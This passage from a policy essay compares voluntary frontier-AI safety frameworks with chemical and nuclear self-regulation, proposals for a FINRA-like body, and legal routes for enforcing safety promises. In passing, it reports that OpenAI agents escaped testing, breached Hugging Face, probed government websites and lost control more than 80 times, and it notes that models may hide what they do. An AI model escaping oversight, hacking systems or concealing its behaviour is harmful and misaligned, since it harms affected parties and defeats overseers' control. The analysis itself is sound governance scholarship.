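In 2002, Yosie, a defender of the industry, responded to the early findings by saying that the programme had replaced its old codes with a modern management system and introduced a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005, every member had to get outside certification.

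Two studies did not find the large improvement that third-party certification should have brought. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found no detectable effect on emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents in a sample of 1,136 facilities.

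A likely reason is that the certifiers assessed how a company managed its risks rather than how much it polluted, so a company with excellent records could pass even if its plant was dirty. This is a concern for the White House accord, because its outside auditors will also assess a company's controls.

Responsible Care did protect the industry's reputation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), measured how far other chemical companies' shares fell when one company had an accident. Before Bhopal, an average accident lowered the share prices of companies in the same line of business by about 0.3%. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, the drop was about 1.1%, and after the program began it was almost zero. Members benefited no more than non-members.

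Together with the pollution studies, this suggests that investors worried less even though the plants didn't become much cleaner. Barnett and King think the programme helped by getting information out quickly after an accident, and it may also have prevented some accidents, so their result doesn't prove that it misled anyone. But a company has less reason to pressure a careless rival if the rival's accidents no longer hurt the company.

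### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear operators formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), credits the institute with surprising success in improving safety. The book's title comes from the institute's founding chairman, who said that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee". Operators expected that another accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them.

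The institute sends teams to inspect each plant, sometimes with executives from other operators as advisers. The teams grade the plant's performance and report directly to its chief executive. A bad grade can raise the operator's insurance premiums.

Its handling of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows both how well this worked and where it stopped working. In January 1988, Austin (1988) sent the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a confidential letter that the institute's president had written to the board of the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric. It recorded more than three years of warnings:

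- December 1984: Inspectors find clear evidence of declining performance and tell the two top executives.
- January 1986: The institute's president writes that standards at the plant are "unacceptably low", and the plant gets the lowest of five grades.
- November 1986: The institute raises the plant's grade by one step after some improvement.
- 31 March 1987: The NRC orders the plant to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on shift.
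- September 1987: The plant, still closed, gets the lowest grade again.

In later interviews, people also reported video games, rubber band fights and an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep. When the institute asked to see the company's investigation, the company first refused, and agreed only after its president insisted.

The institute had identified the problem 27 months before the NRC shut down the plant. Its inspectors were well informed and blunt, far more so than anyone who checked Responsible Care's members in those years. But they gave the plant a slightly better grade four months before the shutdown, and without the NRC's legal power to close the reactors, they couldn't make Philadelphia Electric change.

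The NRC was not always so firm. In 1987, the same year it closed Peach Bottom, an NRC official complained that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself", according to *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) by POGO, a group that investigates government failures.

The evidence that nuclear self-regulation succeeded also comes from a weaker research design than the evidence that chemical self-regulation failed. Rees studied one industry in depth. Nearly every operator joined the institute at about the same time, so there were no similar non-members to compare them with. The government was also changing its own rules after Three Mile Island. The institute probably helped a great deal, but nobody can say how much of the improvement would have happened without it. The effects of voluntary AI frameworks are also hard to measure because almost all the leading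 developers have adopted one.

### Checking the conditions against frontier AI

In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, Andrew King, who worked on two of the chemical studies, says effective programmes have three features: outside pressure that can discipline members, impartial checks, and a forum for changing the rules. In the nuclear case, another feature was the members' shared fear that one of them would have an accident.

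AI developers share some of that fear. OpenAI's runaway agents alarmed its competitors as well as its customers, and executives across the industry soon called for a slowdown. Barnett and King cite similar effects in other industries. When one drug company recalled a product, the shares of 50 rivals fell by 1% on average, and when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company at fault.

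But nuclear operators in the 1980s mostly sold electricity to local customers who couldn't switch. A business that loses confidence in OpenAI can move to Anthropic the same week, so an accident at one developer may increase its rivals' sales. AI developers could also be hurt by accidents at companies that never joined their agreements, including developers abroad that release their models' weights.

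Competition makes peer inspection harder too. A nuclear operator lost little by letting another operator's executives see its control room, but an AI developer would be showing its most valuable secrets to companies that want to copy them. Rubio-Licht reported that Elon Musk nevertheless proposed in September 2026 that leading American and Chinese developers test each other's models before release. Testing a finished model reveals fewer secrets than inspecting the company, but it would miss careless supervision like that which inspectors found at Peach Bottom. Evaluators who work inside the company and don't compete with it are a better substitute, and developers have begun to promise them access.

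Frontier AI does worst on penalties. A developer that ignores its framework or the White House accord doesn't risk losing a membership it needs to do business. Companies also can't easily create such a penalty among themselves. King and Lenox note that antitrust law often limits how far competitors may punish each other for breaking a joint agreement, which was one reason the chemical association had so little control over its members. A self-regulatory body therefore usually needs a law behind it to have real power.

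Frontier developers are at least few in number, whereas the chemical association had about 180 members. A group of six can more easily notice when one member isn't doing its share.

Government regulators only partly back up self-regulation in AI. California and the European Union can fine developers, and New York soon will be able to, but no American agency regularly sends inspectors to them. *Governing AI Without Agencies*, a law article, argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made it easier for companies to challenge federal agencies, and that this will push the country toward self-regulation. The same decisions would also weaken the regulatory threat that made self-regulation work in nuclear power.

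The federal government can act harshly, as it did when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026. It has the bottom of the pyramid and something close to the top, but very little in between. A developer that skips one promised test has little reason to expect Washington to pull its models from the market, and the government has no routine way to warn or fine it.

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied American industrial plants under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to find out when those that had promised to police themselves complied better. Plants were more likely to keep the promise when regulators were closely watching them and their competitors. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of enforcement, and plants with bad records were the least likely to keep it.

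This is a problem for a common view of AI policy, in which governments threaten to pass a law and then accept a promise from companies instead. Companies may not keep such a promise once the threat is gone. The same evidence also suggests that lighter inspection is a poor reward for joining a voluntary programme. Toffel and Short describe one such exchange, in which the Environmental Protection Agency shielded livestock feedlots from enforcement if they took part in a study of their air emissions.

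### A FINRA for AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, proposed an American standards body for frontier models. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that regulates American stockbrokers. As Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains, FINRA writes and enforces rules, licenses professionals and watches for market manipulation. Member fees fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees it.

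The AI body would test new models before release. SiliconANGLE reported that companies would supply most of the computing power and technical staff, while independent experts and open-source representatives would sit on the board. The body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if models became too dangerous, according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI*. Hassabis told Axios he wanted it running "before year-end" (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

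Fortune (2026) reported that Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed the idea and that Sam Altman and Musk both called it thoughtful. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, reports that within days the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. By mid-September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body to test models before deployment. The White House accord followed two weeks later but did not create such a body.

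Amodei preferred a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block models from the day the agency opened. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), participation in Hassabis's body would be voluntary at first. At that stage, the body would resemble Responsible Care much more than FINRA.

FINRA can investigate its members, fine them and exclude them from the market, and most brokers can't practically operate outside it, as the Cato Institute (2026) points out. Over time the SEC has also gone from keeping its power in reserve to taking more direct control of FINRA's rules and decisions. FINRA, the model Hassabis chose, is therefore much closer to enforced self-regulation than to a voluntary club. Critics still complain that it has conflicts of interest and sets its fines too low.

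An AI body would have similar power only if developers needed its approval to sell a model. Congress could require that approval. Insurers and large customers could give the body some of that power by refusing to deal with developers that had not passed its tests, but they would have to be willing to turn down the best model available. The body could also easily lose its independence if the companies it tested could withdraw the staff and computing power it relied on.

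Legal backing would matter even more for a coordinated slowdown. Competitors who agree among themselves to delay their products risk violating antitrust law, while a body acting under federal supervision would face much less of that risk.

Commentators mostly disagree about how much public authority the body needs. Stavros Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, wants independent standards and auditing instead of a regulator that the White House controls. Graham Steele (2026), in a Roosevelt Institute essay on financial crises, instead argues that self-regulatory bodies can play only a narrow role alongside public oversight. After the accord, the Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concluded that it would need either binding enforcement or federal oversight.

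The evidence from the chemical industry supports Steele and the Atlantic Council, because certification there added independent auditors but had no effect that researchers could measure. Gadinis's worry about political control is reasonable, but auditors alone don't stop a company that fails an audit from carrying on. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testing also needs agreed measurements, a way to report failures to the people affected, and a duty to fix those failures.

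The Atlantic Council's two options are not equally good. Well-informed inspectors oversaw Peach Bottom's owner extensively before anyone with the power to close the plant acted. Federal officials who could only observe an AI developer might be in the same position as the institute.

### What older industries can't show

Researchers could judge Responsible Care because chemical plants have accidents often enough for a change in the rate to be measured. The figures from Finger and Gamper-Rabindran imply about 4.3 accidents a year for every 100 plants outside the programme. Across thousands of plants, a 69% cut would show up quickly. Twelve AI developers with the same accident rate would have about one accident every two years, and the same cut would reduce that to about one every six years. Researchers would need well over a decade of records to be confident that such a programme had worked,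 and by then the models would have changed many times.

Smaller AI incidents are easier to count, and OpenAI has disclosed 19. Nuclear engineers use minor faults to judge the risk of a meltdown, because they understand fairly well how a stuck valve can lead to one. Nobody understands as well how an AI agent that escapes from a test might lead to a catastrophe, so a fall in small incidents might not mean that the largest risk has fallen too. The fall could also mean that models have become better at hiding what they do.

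These industries also built their programmes after a disaster. The operators' institute followed Three Mile Island, and Responsible Care followed Bhopal. After the 2010 oil spill, *Safety is not proprietary*, by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, called for both stronger government oversight and a transformation of the industry's own safety culture. Each industry survived its accident and could change afterward, but people who think advanced AI could kill everyone don't expect to get that chance.

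Defenders of voluntary frameworks can reply that the Hugging Face breach may affect AI developers as Three Mile Island affected nuclear operators. That accident killed nobody directly but frightened the operators into inspecting each other. This is the most hopeful use of the comparison, but it depends on how much time AI developers have. At Peach Bottom, 27 months passed between the first clear warning and the shutdown. In September 2026, Amodei thought that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like OpenAI's might be able to take over much of the internet.

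## What existing law can do about a broken safety promise

Because the United States does not routinely inspect frontier AI developers, its laws mostly apply to them after something has gone wrong. After the White House accord, David Sacks said existing security laws would punish companies that neglected the risks. Safety advocates replied that those laws apply only after the damage is done, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026).

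A company can sometimes face penalties for breaking a safety promise even if no accident follows, because several older laws prohibit misleading people. Of the legal routes below, only California's SB 53 deals directly with safety frameworks.

| Route | What has to be proved | Who can sue | Remedy | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act | A statement or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them | The FTC | Usually an order, with fines for breaking it | Few consumers read frameworks |
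| State consumer law | Roughly the same | Attorneys general, and often people who lost something | Court orders, refunds and, for the state, fines | Private plaintiffs need a loss of their own |
| Securities fraud | A materially false statement, usually made knowingly or recklessly | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and investors | Fines or damages | Vague statements don't count, and investors must show a loss |
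| Directors' duties | Bad faith, or a failure to weigh the company's public purpose | Shareholders | Money paid to the company, or a court order | Courts defer to directors |
| Contract or reliance | A binding promise, or a clear one that somebody reasonably relied on, and harm from the breach | The person who received the promise | Damages | Published policies are rarely contracts |
| SB 53 | A breach of the developer's own framework, or a materially misleading statement about it | California's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | The developer writes the framework |

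### Misleading customers

The FTC doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone. Its best precedents are cases about privacy policies, which many companies also wrote before any general law required them to. In 2012 Facebook settled FTC charges that it had broken its privacy promises. It paid no fine, but the settlement put it under a binding order, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception, so a developer that broke a safety promise might face serious financial penalties only if it did so again.

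States can fine a company for a first offense. California's unfair competition law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and the number of violations can be very large. In 2022, a state appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had counted each misleading communication as a separate violation.

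Suppose a company promises in its framework, "We will not release a model that reaches our weapons threshold without a filter against biological misuse." It then releases such a model with no filter.

Breaking a safety promise isn't automatically deception, because the company may have meant what it said and changed its mind later. The consumer claim is strongest if the promise stays on the company's website after the product's release, since it then misleads every new customer about the product. A company that rewrites the page the day before the release avoids most of this problem.

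The state or the FTC would also have to show that the promise mattered to customers. A hospital choosing a supplier might care a great deal about the filter, but someone who uses a chatbot for recipes has probably never opened the framework and may not care. Showing that the promise mattered is much easier if the company repeated it in its advertising or sales material.

### Misleading investors

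Investors who sue under the main securities antifraud rule must show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a materially false statement, that they relied on it when they traded, and that they lost money when the truth came out. For widely traded shares, courts usually presume that investors relied on the market price, which reflects public statements.

In the example, the original promise is a weak basis for a claim because it concerns the future. A stronger basis would be an annual report that says "we follow our safety framework" when managers know the company released the model without its filter. Investors would still need to show a loss. If the model sells well and the shares rise when the missing filter becomes public, they have no damages to claim. The SEC, however, can sue without showing that anyone lost money.

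The SEC's first cases over false claims about AI, in March 2024, were much simpler. Delphia, an investment adviser, had falsely said that it used AI to turn clients' data into investment decisions. Another adviser, Global Predictions, had falsely called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. The two firms settled for a total of $400,000. That June, the SEC sued the founder of Joonko, a private hiring startup, for allegedly defrauding investors of at least $21 million, partly through false claims about the company's AI.

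These cases show that ordinary securities law covers statements about AI, including statements by private companies. But the statements at issue described what a product did at the time, which is easier to check than a promise about a future model. The two advisers also owed their clients special legal duties, so the SEC did not have to prove that they intended to deceive anyone.

### Changing "will" to "aims to"

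Suppose instead that the framework had said, "We aim not to release a model that reaches our weapons threshold without a filter against biological misuse," and the company had done the same thing.

| Claim | "We will not release" | "We aim not to release" |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer deception | Strong if the company kept using the sentence after the release | Fails unless the company had no such aim |
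| Securities fraud | Possible if managers told investors they were following the framework and the shares fell when the truth came out | Probably fails as puffery |
| SB 53: breach of the framework | Clear breach | Probably no breach if the company made a real attempt |
| SB 53: misleading statement | Clear if the company says it complied | Difficult, because the company may well have complied |

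Puffery is a statement too vague or aspirational for a reasonable person to rely on. In 2017 a federal appeals court in California rejected a suit by Hewlett-Packard's investors on this ground. The company had promoted its ethics code, and its chief executive then resigned after breaking it. The court held that an ethics code is inherently aspirational, so publishing one doesn't promise that everybody will follow it. A developer could make the same argument about a safety framework that mostly states aims.

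The word "aims" doesn't protect a company that is lying about its aims. Suppose managers cancelled the filter project in March and the company published its framework in April. The statement was false on the day it appeared, and an email about the cancellation could prove it. Without such a document, outsiders would find it very hard to tell an abandoned aim from one the company tried and failed to meet.

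### Directors and public-benefit status

OpenAI's main business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, so Delaware law requires their directors to weigh profit against a public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. This duty is a limited basis for a safety lawsuit, because only shareholders who own a minimum number of shares can sue to enforce it. A court will also accept the directors' decision if they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and did not choose something that no sensible person would approve.

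Public-benefit status therefore does more to protect directors who want to delay a model than to punish those who don't. If shareholders complain that a six-month delay cost them money, the directors can point to the public purpose.

OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty. When the company restructured in October 2025, it agreed with Delaware's attorney general that the directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, on questions of safety and security. The attorney general therefore has grounds to object if they put a launch ahead of safety, but would still have to find out how they reached the decision.

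Shareholders can also sue directors who made no good-faith effort to monitor a central risk or knowingly ignored warnings. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, shareholders accused its directors of having no proper system for overseeing aircraft safety, and the case settled for $237.5 million. The employees who warned OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach emailed executives, so a shareholder would need evidence that the warnings reached the board or that the board had no way to hear of them.

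SB 53 makes it easier to sue directors over a broken safety promise, because it is now illegal for large developers in California to break their frameworks. Directors may decide that breaking a voluntary promise is worth the bad publicity, but they may not knowingly have the company break the law.

### Contracts and reliance

A published framework is usually not a contract, because the company is describing its policy rather than making a deal with anyone. Northwest Airlines passengers, for example, sued the airline for giving their data to NASA despite its online privacy policy. In 2004 a federal judge ruled that general statements of company policy don't normally create a contract, and noted that the passengers had not claimed to have read the privacy policy.

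Recruits have a better argument, since some read the framework and turned down other jobs because of it. In a 1996 case, California's supreme court let a man sue for fraud after he relied on false promises about pay and job security and left a job in New York for one in Los Angeles. But he had to show that the employer never meant to keep its promises. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy, and a recruit who kept a well-paid job there would also struggle to prove a financial loss.

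A large customer, such as a bank, can avoid having to prove deception or intent by writing the safeguard into its contract with the developer. Few customers have a reason to do this for a filter against biological weapons, though, because most of the people it protects are not customers.

### What SB 53 adds

Under SB 53, California's attorney general can sue a developer for breaching its own safety framework. The attorney general doesn't have to show that a customer was misled, that an investor lost money, or even that anyone read the framework.

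The statute also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risks of their models or how they manage those risks. Large developers may not make such statements about whether they are following their frameworks, either. Neither ban covers a statement that was reasonable and made in good faith.

Only the attorney general can sue for the penalties, which depend on how serious the violation is and are capped at $1 million per violation. That is very little for a company of this size. If a promised safeguard would delay a launch and cost the developer $50 million, the state would have to prove more than 50 separate violations, even at the maximum penalty, before breaking the promise cost more than keeping it. If the company expected a 50% chance of losing in court, it would take more than 100 violations for the expected penalty to exceed the cost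 of the delay.

Consumer law can impose much larger penalties than SB 53, though a violation of SB 53 is easier to prove. At $2,500 each, 20,000 misleading statements would cost a company $50 million, and a popular chatbot has many times that number of users.

### The complaint about OpenAI's missing risk tiers

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, California's AI safety law, at least three times that year. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework in May, as the law requires. In it, OpenAI promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

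OpenAI then released GPT-5.6, first as a preview and later in full, and GPT-6 Astra, all without publishing any tiers. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "critical" for cyberattacks. But according to the Midas Project, that framework doesn't cover loss of control, the danger that OpenAI's agents had just demonstrated.

OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices fit particular legal requirements. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, in which case the dispute would be about what it had to publish.

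When a safety promise is specific, outsiders can check whether a company kept it. The Midas Project based its complaint on a comparison of two sets of public documents. If a court agreed with the complaint and counted each release as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million. If the court counted each of the four missing ratings per release as a violation, the maximum would be $12 million. That is about 0.0014% of OpenAI's $850 billion valuation by investors, as reported in the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026).

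The Midas Project can't sue OpenAI for these penalties itself. It can only publish its analysis and hope that the attorney general acts.

### The state and federal cases

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The first page of the suit lists the unfair competition law and a public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. Bonta had opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach in August and served a subpoena in late September, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

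The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of telling the public that it tested its models in secure environments under robust monitoring, when it had ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping. It also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Most of the public assurances were claims about the company's current practices, so they are easier to prove false than a promise about a future release.

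The investigation has also produced information that OpenAI had not disclosed voluntarily. The company had published 19 incidents by mid-October. The state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI has since admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, although the two counts may use different definitions. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state still accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by withholding details of other incidents. No court has ruled on these allegations.

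Florida's case is older and broader. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally in June under the state's consumer law. Most of the complaint concerns ordinary users. It alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable while the chatbot encouraged suicides and helped mass shooters. A federal judge sent the case back to state court in September (Dickerson 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

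On 28 September Uthmeier asked the court for a temporary injunction that would block OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight, arguing that the company could not regulate its own technology. Walker and Lotz (2026), in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, reported that the request cites the Hugging Face breach, the attempted hacks of US government websites and the collection of children's data. OpenAI replied that it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". No ruling had been reported by early December.

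Florida is seeking court supervision of how OpenAI develops future products, the most ambitious remedy anyone has sought. Consumer law normally lets a court order a company to stop misleading people, and OpenAI could comply with such an order by changing its advertisements. To win supervision, Florida would have to persuade the court that deception about one product justifies overseeing how the company develops the next.

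The FTC may bring its own case. It opened an inquiry in the summer into OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers over risks to consumers, and confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) adds that the inquiry covers allegations of unfair or deceptive acts and that the agency plans to request information from METR. The FTC has not said which statements it is examining.

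### The Hugging Face lawsuit

A lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach hardly raises the question of promises. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) filed it in San Francisco on 29 September. Duball called it a class action, but Bot Mutiny's fuller account, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), says LASST is suing over its own injury and asking for no damages.

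LASST argues that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law by entering Hugging Face's systems without permission. OpenAI can't defend itself by arguing that its agents acted autonomously, because a state law in force since January 2026 bars that defense for companies that developed or used the AI system alleged to have caused the harm.

LASST is suing under the unfair competition law, so it has to show that it lost money or property itself. That is difficult because OpenAI's agents hacked a different company. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other work to brief regulators and the public about the breach. California's supreme court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, but OpenAI can reply that LASST exists to brief people about AI incidents.

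LASST wants an order forbidding OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without authorization, whether directly or through its agents. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said the group sued because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, had not.

### What going public changes for Anthropic

Investors could sue Anthropic for fraud when it was private, but it had far fewer investors then and no daily share price for measuring their losses from a false statement. Now that its shares trade publicly, a sudden fall in the share price after a safety scandal would probably lead to a class action within days.

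The strictest liability covers the documents Anthropic used to sell its shares. If a material statement in them was false, an investor who bought in the offering doesn't have to prove that the company knew. The legal protection that listed companies normally have for forecasts also doesn't cover initial public offerings. Anthropic planned to sell roughly 801 million shares. If a material statement proved false and the shares fell $2 below the offering price as a result, damages could approach $1.6 billion, or 1,600 times the largest penalty for a single violation of SB 53.

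These rules apply to the framework only if the offering documents repeat its promises. A careful company will therefore say as little as possible to investors about what it will do, and will describe the risks at length. Duball reported that Anthropic warned in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and said it was unclear which laws would apply to harm from chatbots. Such warnings help investors but also make it harder for them to claim later that the company misled them.

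Going public also makes it easier for shareholders to enforce Anthropic's public purpose. Shareholders in a public benefit corporation normally need 2% of its shares to sue over how directors balanced profit against that purpose, but if the company is listed, $2 million worth is enough when that is less than 2%. At the $70 to $78 per share that Anthropic planned to charge, this is about 26,000 to 29,000 shares, which a few wealthy safety advocates could buy together. They would probably lose, because courts defer so much to directors, but even an unsuccessful suit might force the company to disclose how it made a decision.

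### Why liability rewards vague promises

A company can reduce all of these risks by promising less in its framework. If a developer publishes a three-tier rating system and then faces a complaint for not using it, its competitors have a reason not to publish one.

The strength of this incentive depends on the penalty. Suppose a firm promise earns a company trust worth 10, and a vague one earns 6. A careful company estimates a 10% chance that it will have to break the firm promise, while a careless one estimates 90%. If every breach brings a penalty, the careful company prefers the vague promise once the penalty exceeds 40, and the careless company prefers it once the penalty exceeds about 4.4.

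Liability between those two figures is useful because the careful company writes "will" while the careless one writes "aims to", and readers can learn from the difference. Above 40, both write "aims to" and outsiders learn very little from the framework. Real companies can't predict the penalty nearly this well. It could be $3 million under SB 53 or more than a billion in a securities case, so cautious lawyers will tend to plan for the larger figure.

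Ambiguous wording already helps developers. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant something narrower. Anthropic moved from commitments to goals that month, which also reduced its legal exposure, though the company gave other reasons for the change.

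Under SB 53, a large developer can't escape liability by publishing nothing, but it can still publish a vague framework. As Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Forlini, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." New York's requirement to describe each topic "in detail" should help a little. A legislature could do much more by requiring particular safeguards, such as a tested filter against biological misuse, because a company can't weaken a statute by rewriting its own framework.

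Laws about conduct also give companies no incentive to promise less. California's computer crime law, for example, applies equally to a developer with a strict framework, a vague one or none at all. But no one can use that law until a developer's agents have broken into something.

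## How much frameworks have changed what developers do

A court applying SB 53 has to decide whether a developer followed its framework. Anyone judging frameworks as policy also has to consider the framework's counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what the developer did and what it would have done without the framework. This effect can be zero even if the developer followed its framework completely.

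Compliance with a framework can be a poor measure of how much the framework changed what a developer did. Suppose two developers each promise to run ten safety tests before a release. The first runs all ten, but its security team would have run them anyway. The second runs only seven, but would have run two without the promise. A compliance scorecard would rank the first developer higher, even though its promise changed nothing and the second developer's promise led to five extra tests.

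### How researchers can estimate the effect

Nobody can observe the same company with and without a framework, so researchers have to use substitutes, and each has its own bias.

| Method | What researchers compare | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories and non-signatories | Companies that made a promise and companies that didn't | Large or careful companies are more likely to sign, so the promise gets credit for their size or caution |
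| Before and after | The same company's conduct on either side of the promise | Models, laws and customers' demands change too |
| Tracing a decision | What a company knew, wrote and did on each date | Several causes often push the same way, and outsiders see only the cases that become public |
| Insiders' testimony | What staff did and what they think they would have done otherwise | Staff have jobs, shares and reputations to protect |

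These methods can also understate the effect. If companies that never signed copy those that did, as non-members may have done in the chemical industry, the two groups look alike. A before-and-after comparison can miss changes a company makes while preparing its framework, months before publishing it.

Researchers can estimate a pledge's effect by comparing how much signatories and non-signatories changed after it. Suppose signatories' safety scores rise from 40 to 60, while non-signatories' scores rise from 30 to 45. Signatories gained 20 points and non-signatories gained 15, so the estimated effect of the pledge is 5 points. This assumes that both groups would have improved by the same amount without the pledge. It also requires a group that didn't sign, which is hard to find among the leading AI developers.

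### The White House pledges of 2023

The most thorough study of whether AI companies keep voluntary promises covers the pledges they made to the Biden White House. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies that signed between July 2023 and July 2024. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models or ran a program to detect insider threats. Two of the researchers independently scored every company, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

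The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The companies did worst on securing their model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The best three, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, met only two of the three indicators.

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company with excellent security could still score zero. Companies have good reasons to say little about how they guard their weights, and only one of the eight commitments called for public reporting. Some signatories also develop few models of their own. But every security indicator had at least one company that met it publicly, so the others could probably have disclosed more without helping thieves.

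High scores can also mislead. The companies did best on marking AI-generated audio and images, averaging 92%, but half of them had no model that produced either, so several got full scores because they had no such content to mark. All 16 met the indicator for reporting what their models can do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. A company that wants to sell a model will describe its abilities even if it never promised the White House it would.

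Another problem is that a company could earn a point for something it had done before it made the promise. The researchers' automated searches covered anything a company had done since the beginning of 2023, more than six months before the first companies signed and about 18 months before Apple did.

Early signatories did much better than late ones. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with about 45% for the eight that signed that September. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with about 40% for the other ten companies.

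These two findings largely overlap, because six of the seven early signatories were the six Forum members. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, level with the lowest scorers in the September group. Its score gives no sign that signing early made a company more careful, but one company is weak evidence, especially as Microsoft had hired away most of Inflection's staff in March 2024.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. Forum membership may also have helped, since the Forum publishes technical reports on how to carry out such commitments. But it is at least as likely that companies with big safety teams both join the Forum and score well.

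The study covered only companies that had signed the pledges, so it can't show what the pledges changed. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories publish a report after six months, partly to clarify whether they did anything differently because of their pledge.

### When large companies are the ones that sign

Comparing signatories with companies that refused would help show whether frameworks change what developers do, but only if the two groups were otherwise similar. If researchers scored ten companies that signed a pledge and ten that didn't, and nine of the signatories were large while nine of the others were small, a difference in scores could be due to company size rather than the pledge.

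| | Signed | Did not sign |
|---|---|---|
| Large companies | 75 (nine companies) | 65 (one company) |
| Small companies | 50 (one company) | 40 (nine companies) |
| Average | 72.5 | 42.5 |

The signatories score 30 points higher on average, but only 10 points higher among companies of the same size. Company size explains the other 20 points, because large companies can afford more staff to run tests and write up the results.

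The pledge therefore added at most 10 points, provided that the signatories' other differences also raised their scores. If the signatories already cared more about safety, and that added 7 points, the pledge added only 3. The calculation also depends heavily on the one large company that refused and the one small company that signed, and either might be unusual.

### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

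Without a good comparison group, researchers have to trace individual decisions. OpenAI's conduct in the summer of 2026 is a useful case because the company had a written rule for dangerous models and dealt with a major incident around the time the rule became relevant.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified the safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. A critic pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI had not yet written that standard in 2025.

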